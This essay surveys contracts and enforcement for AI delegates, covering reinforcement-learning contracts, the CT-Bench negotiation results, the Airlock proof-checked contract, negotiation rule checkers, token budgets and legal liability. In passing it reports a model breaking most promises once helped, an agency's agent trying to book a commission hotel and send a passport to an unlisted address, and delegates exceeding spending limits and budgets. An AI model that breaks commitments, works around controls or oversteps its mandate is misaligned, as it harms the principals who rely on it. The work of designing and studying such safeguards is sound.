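Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Programs trained this way often fail to cooperate, because each learns to pursue only its own reward. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let such programs sign contracts. One program proposes a rule for transferring reward between them, based on the situation and each program's actions. If none of the others vetoes the rule, the simulation makes the transfers automatically. The programs can still choose any action, but the transfers reduce the reward they get for some actions.

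In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. A player therefore always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Suppose a contract makes a defector pay the other player a fine of 1.5. If only one defects, both now get −1.5. Each player then does better to cooperate whatever the other does, and both accept the contract because they get −1 with it and −2 without it.

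Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if programs can see everything relevant to their game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total reward. The proposer can keep everything above what the others would get without a contract, so it gains most when the total is largest. In the capacity example, the first firm would propose a heavy fine for Cheating plus a signing fee of 2. Both firms would then Honour and end up with 5 and 1 respectively. The second firm would get the same without a contract, so enforcement prevents breach but doesn't raise the second principal's floor.

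Letting both sides propose doesn't solve this. With two or more proposers, the total payoff may fall short because one of them may manoeuvre to improve what it would get by rejecting the other's proposal. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers instead, though this may reduce the total.

The enforcer also has to know who deviated. In general, a contract must depend on every player's action, but if each possible deviation leads to a recognisably different result, the enforcer can tell from the result alone who is responsible.

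The experiments used groups of two, four and eight programs in five games. In one, *Cleanup*, players earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so programs trained separately neglect it. A contract can pay players for each piece of waste they remove. In another game, cars delay an ambulance that loses 100 for every moment it waits, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance can pay the cars to make way.

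With contracts, the programs generally earned much more in total than without them. In the more complex games, they nearly always earned at least as much as a single program trained to control all the players. The exception was a two-player apple harvest with so much space that the players hardly got in each other's way. Standard training often failed in larger groups because the programs had to learn how to respond to contracts and which ones to propose at the same time. Training them first on randomly chosen contracts, and only then letting them propose and vote, worked better.

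Programs that could only give reward away voluntarily did not do nearly as well. A voluntary gift doesn't change anyone's incentives, and neither does a promise, because nobody has to follow through on either. The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, such as a payment per piece of waste, and the programs chose only the amount. Delegates in a real negotiation would also have to work out what to pay for.

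A third party can also pay agents for good behaviour. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who pays learning agents for results but can't see their actions. Such a principal could be a platform that wants its users' delegates to cooperate. Payments can't be negative, so the principal can reward agents but not fine them.

This makes good behaviour more expensive. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a careful action that costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, and a free one that succeeds 10% of the time. If the principal pays b for success, the agent chooses the careful action when

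0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b,

so b must be at least 1. The principal then pays 0.9 on average for work that costs the agent 0.8. With fines, it could pay 0.9 for success and charge 0.1 for failure. The agent would have the same incentive, and the average payment would fall to 0.8. A delegate that owns nothing, and whose principal is out of reach, has to be treated like the agent that can't pay fines.

Ivanov and colleagues find suitable payments by repeatedly working out how the agents would respond to the current payments, then improving the payments given that response. They tested the method on the Coin Game, in which players are tempted to take each other's coins. The learned payments raised the players' total reward significantly more than a simpler hand-designed scheme that paid out the same amount.

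### Contracts that language models negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write useful contracts for themselves. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game in which two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Most tiles are red or blue, and stepping on a tile uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the corners. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, while a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing.

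On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish without the other's chips. On another 20, neither can. On the remaining 40, only the red player can.

In the main version of the game, a player can promise to pay for the partner's later moves but may break the promise when the time comes. Before playing, the two could also negotiate one of three contracts:

- A *tile contract* in code lists the tiles that each player will pay for, and the game makes the payments automatically. A player who can't pay scores 0.
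- A *points contract* in code transfers up to 20 points from a player who reaches the goal to the other.
- A *natural-language contract* covers tiles too, but consists of the negotiation itself. Another language model rereads it at every move and decides whether it applies.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two sizes of Qwen 3. Each played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish. In the table, joint reward is the players' combined score as a fraction of the maximum possible. The last column comes from a version of the game in which players swapped chips directly instead of making promises.

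| Contract | Joint reward | Both players finish | Joint reward with direct swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0.81 |
| Tiles, in code | 0.89 | 79% | 0.84 |
| Points, in code | 0.78 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Tiles, in natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 0.73 |

Only the tile contract written in code clearly helped, and mainly where players otherwise had to rely on promises, since a direct swap leaves less to enforce. The improvement came almost entirely from three models. Joint reward rose from 0.72 to 0.88 for GPT-4.1, from 0.66 to 0.90 for the larger Qwen model and from 0.52 to 0.82 for the smaller one. The other three models already scored between 0.84 and 0.97 without a contract and hardly changed.

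On the boards where each player needs the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the tile contract in code and 46% with the natural-language one. The models agreed to pay for about the same number of tiles in either form, roughly 1.3 per player. Each player needed two, so they had to make further deals. They proposed 1.4 such deals per game with the natural-language contract, compared with 3.0 with the code contract. They cited the natural-language contract in 94% of their refusals to trade, and the code contract in 74%. With the natural-language contract, they seem to have relied on an agreement that didn't cover everything they needed.

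Misreading by the judging model is a less likely explanation, because the model wrongly approved only 3 of the 1,155 moves checked. The check covered only approved moves, so it doesn't rule out that the model sometimes refused moves the contract covered.

On boards where only one player could finish alone, the tile contract written in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player could have demanded something extra in return for its help but often accepted an even exchange of tiles. Only 6% of these games ended with both players scoring higher than they could have alone.

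The points contract produced much more unequal terms. In one negotiation, the stronger player opened by demanding 20 points and offering none, and settled for 18, still giving none. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated an average advantage of 12.9 points when both players could see each other's position, but only 5.1 when neither could. A principal with a weak fallback therefore has good reason to keep it secret, even when the contract will be fully enforceable.

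The clearest evidence about breach comes from games between different models. Without a contract, the smaller Qwen model kept 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1 when it moved first. It used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. The table shows average scores on boards where each player needed the other, and where the highest joint score would give each player 70.

| First mover | Second mover | Scores without a contract | Scores with the tile contract in code |
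|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

The contract raised both players' scores in both orders, including those of the model that broke its promises.

These results have limits. All six models date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones. GPT-4.1 played each board five times in each setting of the main version, but the other models played each one only once. The prompts told both players the best route to the goal, so the models didn't have to find it. The game carried out every required transfer, so the benchmark can't show what happens when an enforcer misses breaches or can't collect.

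### Commitments that nobody can undo

A binding contract also holds the parties to their mistakes. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines negotiations in which the parties make many small binding commitments, one deal at a time, and receive their payoffs only at the end. Some games come from a random generator, and others from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise.

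The benchmark tests planning and learning programs, not language models. The planning programs differ in how they value an unfinished set of commitments. One counts only the payoff the commitments would give if the game ended immediately. A cautious one assumes good outcomes will happen anyway, so it looks mainly at how much a new commitment could reduce its payoff. A pessimistic one assumes the other players will carry out any harm they can credibly threaten, so it accepts some losses now to secure gains.

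The table shows how negotiation changed the players' total payoff in games where their interests were often opposed. Zero means the total was the same as when everyone acted alone.

| Type of game | Immediate payoff | Cautious | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gains to be had | 46.9 | −260.5 | 53.7 |
| Gains and losses balanced | 14.5 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Mostly losses, with traps | −12.8 | 11.6 | −196.6 |

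The traps are deals that look attractive at first but lead to large losses later. No program did best in every kind of game, and each did worse than no negotiation in at least one. Some averages are very uncertain, especially the −260.5, which has a standard error of 240. Two programs that learned from experience also did worse than no negotiation, by about 45 points. A delegate that can't judge where a series of commitments will lead may therefore be better off signing nothing, or insisting on a right to leave, which the benchmark doesn't test.

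### What the contract leaves out

A penalty applies only to what the contract describes. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation that matters. If two firms agree on a penalty for withholding machines, one that supplies very slow machines may owe nothing.

Language models make this problem worse by writing poor contracts. In Sajja and Zimmermann's experiment, the models could have used ordinary language to cover events such as a change in demand, but they didn't. Their contracts were worth less than those of a program that only made gradual concessions. In one CT-Bench negotiation, a player promised its partner a red chip for a blue tile, and its next draft left out a tile that the partner couldn't pay for. If the partner hadn't caught both errors before signing, the game would have enforced a contract that didn't get the partner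 to the goal.

A judge who interprets the contract can fill some gaps. For example, the parties could agree to compensate each other for any serious harm and let the judge decide what counts as serious. Code can't apply such a term unless somebody has defined serious harm in advance. Wyse and colleagues warn that contracts in code may do less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome. Their game favours code because both players can see the whole board and nothing unexpected happens, so the poor results of natural-language contracts there don't show that code would also do better in a less predictable setting.

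Gaps in a contract can also prevent useful investments. Suppose a firm could create 3 in extra value by spending 2 to adapt its software to its partner's machines. The contract doesn't mention this value, and the partner can withhold it by refusing to cooperate. Once the firm has spent the money, the two bargain over the 3 and split it equally. The firm gets 1.5, a loss of 0.5, so it won't adapt its software, although together the two would have gained 1. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. A clause that reimburses the firm would solve it, but only if somebody thinks of the investment before the contract is signed.

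An incomplete contract can even lower a principal's floor. In an earlier version of the capacity example, the partner could copy the firm's customer data over the shared connection. The firm then got −4 if it Honoured or Cheated, but it could limit its loss to 1 by Blocking. Suppose the firms now sign a contract with a penalty of 4 for Cheating or Blocking, but neither thinks to forbid copying the data. Blocking, the firm's only protection, now yields −5 instead of −1, so the most the firm can guarantee itself falls from −1 to −4. A right to leave for a payment of 1 would have limited its loss to 2, even if nobody foresaw what the partner might do.

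## Stopping a breach before it happens

A contract with penalties could lower a firm's floor to −4 because nobody had thought to forbid copying its data. The firms could instead have a program control the shared connection and accept only listed actions, such as running a job and returning the result. The partner then can't copy the data, even if neither firm thought of that risk. If the penalty of 4 for Cheating or Blocking still applies, the firm gets 3 by Honouring when its partner Honours and 4 in compensation when its partner doesn't, so its floor rises from −4 to 3.

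A penalty lowers the payoff from breaking a deal but still lets a delegate break it. Prevention removes the option, so it also works on a delegate that has nothing to lose, has misunderstood the deal or wants to do harm. But prevention can only stop actions, so a program on the connection can't make the partner's machines run if they are down. It also stops breaches that would leave both sides better off, unless the contract includes a way to leave.

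### Escrow and smart contracts

In *escrow*, a third party holds money or goods until an agreed condition is met. Suppose Rowan pays an escrow service the $65 for the bicycle before Celine hands it over. Celine knows the money exists, and Rowan can get it back if the bicycle never arrives.

But the service must find out whether the bicycle arrived. If it pays Celine only when Rowan confirms delivery, and otherwise refunds Rowan after a week, Rowan gains $65 by keeping the bicycle and saying nothing. If it always pays Celine after a week, she gains by not sending the bicycle. A courier's record would help, but it shows only that a parcel arrived, not that the bicycle in it works.

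Escrow is simpler when both sides of the exchange are digital. A program can hold the payment and a concert ticket, then either release both or return both. This is called *automatic settlement*, and it means neither party has to deliver first.

A *smart contract* is a program that settles agreements automatically on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Once the parties have deposited their money, neither can stop the program from following its rules. The program can check anything on the ledger, such as deposits, transfers and signed messages. It can't check a bicycle or a hotel room, so it needs an *oracle*, a service that reports outside facts to the ledger. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) notes that technical safeguards can establish which source a report came from, but what the report means still depends on the source.

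### A contract that checks every action

Ciliberto and colleagues' own proposal covers actions outside a blockchain, including making bookings and payments and sending documents. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency runs its agent for its own business, and the family can't inspect that agent.

The agency's agent works inside the *Airlock*, a program that controls every tool the agent can use. Anyone may host the Airlock, because both sides can read its code and verify which version is running. They then sign a contract written in a formal language, with these terms:

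- *Budget*: the agent may never commit more than 2,000 euros, including fees.
- *Hotels*: the agent may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- *Passport*: the agent may send it only to the consulate.
- *Goal*: the agent must obtain confirmed bookings for all three nights and a visa.
- *Payment*: the agency receives 300 euros from escrow, separate from the budget, when its agent proves that it has reached the goal.
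- *Refund*: the family gets the 300 euros back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass after signing.

No formula can define a good hotel, so the parties also choose a language model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The model's recorded rating counts as the truth under the contract. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the 300 euros before the work starts. If anything the contract requires is missing at that point, the Airlock returns what it holds and the contract never begins.

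Before each action, the agent must prove that the action keeps to the contract. A *state* is a record of everything relevant, such as the money committed and the hotels rated so far. Write C(s) if state s satisfies all the clauses. The agent sees only part of the state, so it must prove that

If a state s satisfies C and matches what the agent sees, then every state s′ that the action could lead to from s also satisfies C.

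This includes the states that occur while the action is under way. The agent must also prove that the tool's description covers the requested action, because otherwise the action's effects would be unknown.

The agent writes its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. The world may change while the agent works on its proof, so the proof must allow for a certain number of the Airlock's routine steps. If more steps pass, the request expires.

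Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a session in which the agency's agent is not entirely honest.

| Agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Rate the Belvedere | 5, and the same again on a second request |
| Rate the Aurora | 8 |
| Book the Aurora for the first night for 900 euros | Booked |
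| Send the passport to an address from an email | Rejected, because it isn't the consulate's |
| Claim payment while the visa is pending | Rejected |
| Send the passport to the consulate | Sent, and the consulate grants the visa |
| Claim payment with all nights booked and the visa granted | 300 euros released |

To book the Aurora, the agent has to show that 8 is at least 7 and that 900 is at most 2,000. The 900 euros is a cap that includes fees, so the hotel can't charge more. That leaves 1,100 euros for the other two nights. A simpler rule that limited each night to a third of the budget would have rejected the booking, even though the trip could still stay within 2,000 euros.

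The agency doesn't need the family's approval to collect its 300 euros. This solves the problem with Rowan's escrow service, as long as the Airlock has reliable records of the bookings and the visa.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment of the contract, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. The contract can start only in a state that satisfies the clauses. The Airlock accepts an action only after checking a proof that, starting from such a state, the action keeps the clauses satisfied throughout. Somebody must also prove, before the contract starts, that the steps the Airlock takes on its own do the same.

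They also prove that the contract can end in only three ways: it never begins, it pays the agency after the agent has reached the goal, or it terminates under the agreed conditions. If the contract has begun and has a deadline, payment or termination starts by that deadline.

These guarantees hold even for a malicious agent, but they rest on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for the trip |
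|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It accepts only valid proofs |
| The tool descriptions are complete | They allow for every reply a hotel might send |
| The Airlock's own steps are safe | Starting, waiting and refunding never break a clause |
| The Airlock runs as designed | The action it carries out is the one it checked |
| The records match the world | A hotel never charges more than the recorded maximum |
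| The clauses express what the parties want | A trip that satisfies them is one the family can use |
| The agent is isolated | It can affect the bookings, money and passport only through the Airlock |

The parties can support several of these with proofs and software tests. They will find it harder to establish whether the clauses express what they want. For example, a contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that another AI agent could help draft the clauses and look for useless trips that would satisfy them, though the parties would still have to judge the examples it finds.

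The theorems don't guarantee that anybody books the trip. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, and no general method can prove or disprove every statement that a contract might require an agent to prove. A bank may also fail to complete a payment that the Airlock has ordered. The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves the case of several agents sharing resources to a sequel. It reports no field trial, so nobody knows yet how often agents would find their proofs in time or what such contracts would cost to write.

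### What the family and the agency can count on

Suppose the trip is worth 2,500 euros to the family. If the agent completes it, the family pays at most 2,300 euros and gains at least 200. But the agent might book three nights that it can't cancel, and the consulate might then refuse the visa. The family would get its 300 euros back but lose up to 2,000, so its floor is −2,000 euros.

A clause that forbids booking until the consulate grants the visa would prevent this loss, apart from any visa fees. But the clause would make the trip impossible if the consulate asked to see a booking first.

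The contract doesn't secure a good price either. If equally good hotels were available for 1,200 euros, the family could gain 1,000. The agency's agent may still spend the full 2,000 on hotels rated 7 that pay the agency a commission, because those bookings satisfy the clauses. To prevent this, the family would need a clause about the prices of alternatives and a reliable source for those prices.

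The agency can always claim its fee if it reaches the goal in time, but it may not be paid for its effort, because the consulate can refuse the visa even when the agent has done everything correctly.

Stronger enforcement can also make one party worse off. In the lawsuit example, a delegate gained 0.5 at the other side's expense by committing to sue if the talks failed. A system that makes commitments unbreakable would make this threat more credible. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that some contracts might need additional approval or disclosure before anyone can use an Airlock to enforce them.

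### Checking messages and budgets

The Airlock enforces a contract that the parties have already made, but a different kind of check can apply while they negotiate. Many agents communicate through two standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. These standards specify how messages travel but don't check whether the offers in them follow the rules of a negotiation.

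*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds negotiation rules to A2A, along with a program that reads each message before the counterparty does. In bargaining, the deadline can't move and the two sides' shares can't add up to more than the whole. In a sealed-bid auction, no bid may reach another bidder before the auction closes. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender. If a message follows the rules but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one, the program forwards it with a note.

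In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining test, two delegates divided 100 units of each of two goods. Each delegate valued a different good at 2 per unit and the other at 1. The highest possible combined value was 400, and an even split gave 300, or 75% of that. The test ran 30 trials per condition with two models from Meta's Llama family, both well behind current models. The last two columns cover only the trials that ended in agreement.

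| Model | Condition | Agreement reached | Average share of best total | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

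(Two of the three failures in Llama 3.1's free conversations were really agreements that the scoring software had missed.)

Albayaydh and Zhao consider the smaller spread of results their most robust finding. The effect is clear for Llama 3.1, but with 30 trials per condition, the change for Llama 4 Scout could easily be due to chance. The table also provides little evidence about payoff floors. Delegates could obey the rules in every message and still reach a deal in which one takes all of both goods. The total would be 300, the same as for an even split, but the other delegate would get nothing.

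A program that reads only the messages also can't detect whether a bid matches the bidder's true value, because it has no access to that value. In an auction test, three bidders competed for one item and the winner paid the second-highest bid, a rule under which bidding one's true value is always at least as good as any other bid. With both models, the right bidder won in all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value of 90 every time, but Llama 3.1's did so only once and ranged from 75 to 100. In a third test, three delegates had to agree on how to divide five tasks, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute the failures to the difficulty of the task and a flaw in their own setup.

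*Agent Contracts*, the framework that halts agents when they exceed their resource limits, addresses a simpler kind of loss. It cites a 2025 report of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. In one of its tests, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. (Tokens are the short pieces of text by which companies usually charge for language models.) With the limits, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop.

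The average of 3,461 tokens is far below the limit of 50,000, so the token limit probably stopped few agents. The agents with limits also had fewer rounds and received regular updates on their remaining budget, and either could explain most of the saving.

In another test, an orchestrating program divided a token budget among three agents that researched and wrote reports on 50 topics. The program never allocated more than the total, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The monitor receives the token count for a call to a language model only when the call ends, so an agent can exceed its budget by as much as its last call uses. A principal that needs a hard limit must set the budget below that limit by the most tokens one call can use. The Airlock avoids this problem by requiring proof of the most an action can use before the action starts,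 which is possible only if that maximum is known.

### Who answers for a delegate's breach

Suppose Rowan tells an AI delegate to pay at most $60, but it agrees to a price of $75 with Celine, and Rowan refuses to pay. Celine can't sue the delegate, because the law doesn't generally treat software as a person. Can she hold Rowan to the deal?

UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on international trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). It takes effect in a country only if that country enacts it. Under the model law, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract just because no human reviewed it or its terms are in computer code. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. A party also can't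 escape the legal consequences of breaking a rule just because it used an automated system.

As an exception, Celine can't rely on the delegate's acceptance if Rowan could not reasonably have expected it and Celine knew, or should have known, that he didn't. She has no reason to suspect anything at $75, so Rowan owes the money, but at $7,500 she should have realised that something had gone wrong. A limit in the prompt therefore protects Rowan only if the delegate keeps to it. As evidence accumulates that delegates sometimes exceed their authority, principals may also find it harder to argue that they could not have expected this.

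Existing law already tends to hold principals responsible for what their software agents do. Nearly all American states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets electronic agents form contracts that no person has reviewed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

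In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a customer's trading program that sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that the reversal broke the exchange's contract with the customer. To decide whether the customer had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known, and did not find that he had expected the other side to trade by mistake. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but it is less clear whose knowledge would matter for a language model whose offers nobody wrote in advance.

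Businesses can use their own contracts to regulate automated contracting without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this purpose, prepared for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute has not yet approved the draft. The terms let firms agree on which automated systems they may use. If a firm uses any other system, the contract can treat this as a breach, or make that firm bear the legal effects and compensate its partner for any losses.

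The draft also offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome. Suppose a firm's delegate promises 20 machines although its mandate allows only 10. Under the first definition, only actions outside the limits stated in the contract are unexpected, so the promise stands unless the contract mentions the limit of 10. Under the second, an outcome is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, which depends on the delegate and its agreed purpose. Under the third, any departure from the limits a firm has set for its own delegate is unexpected, so the promise could be unexpected even though the partner could not have seen the limit. If the contract excuses unexpected outcomes, the partner would then bear the loss.

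Similar choices arise when a preventive system fails. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties record before signing who is responsible for each remaining assumption and what happens if it is false. For example, if a bank statement shows a charge above the agreed maximum, the contract could pay the family from a reserve. Before the work begins, somebody has to set aside enough money to cover the loss.
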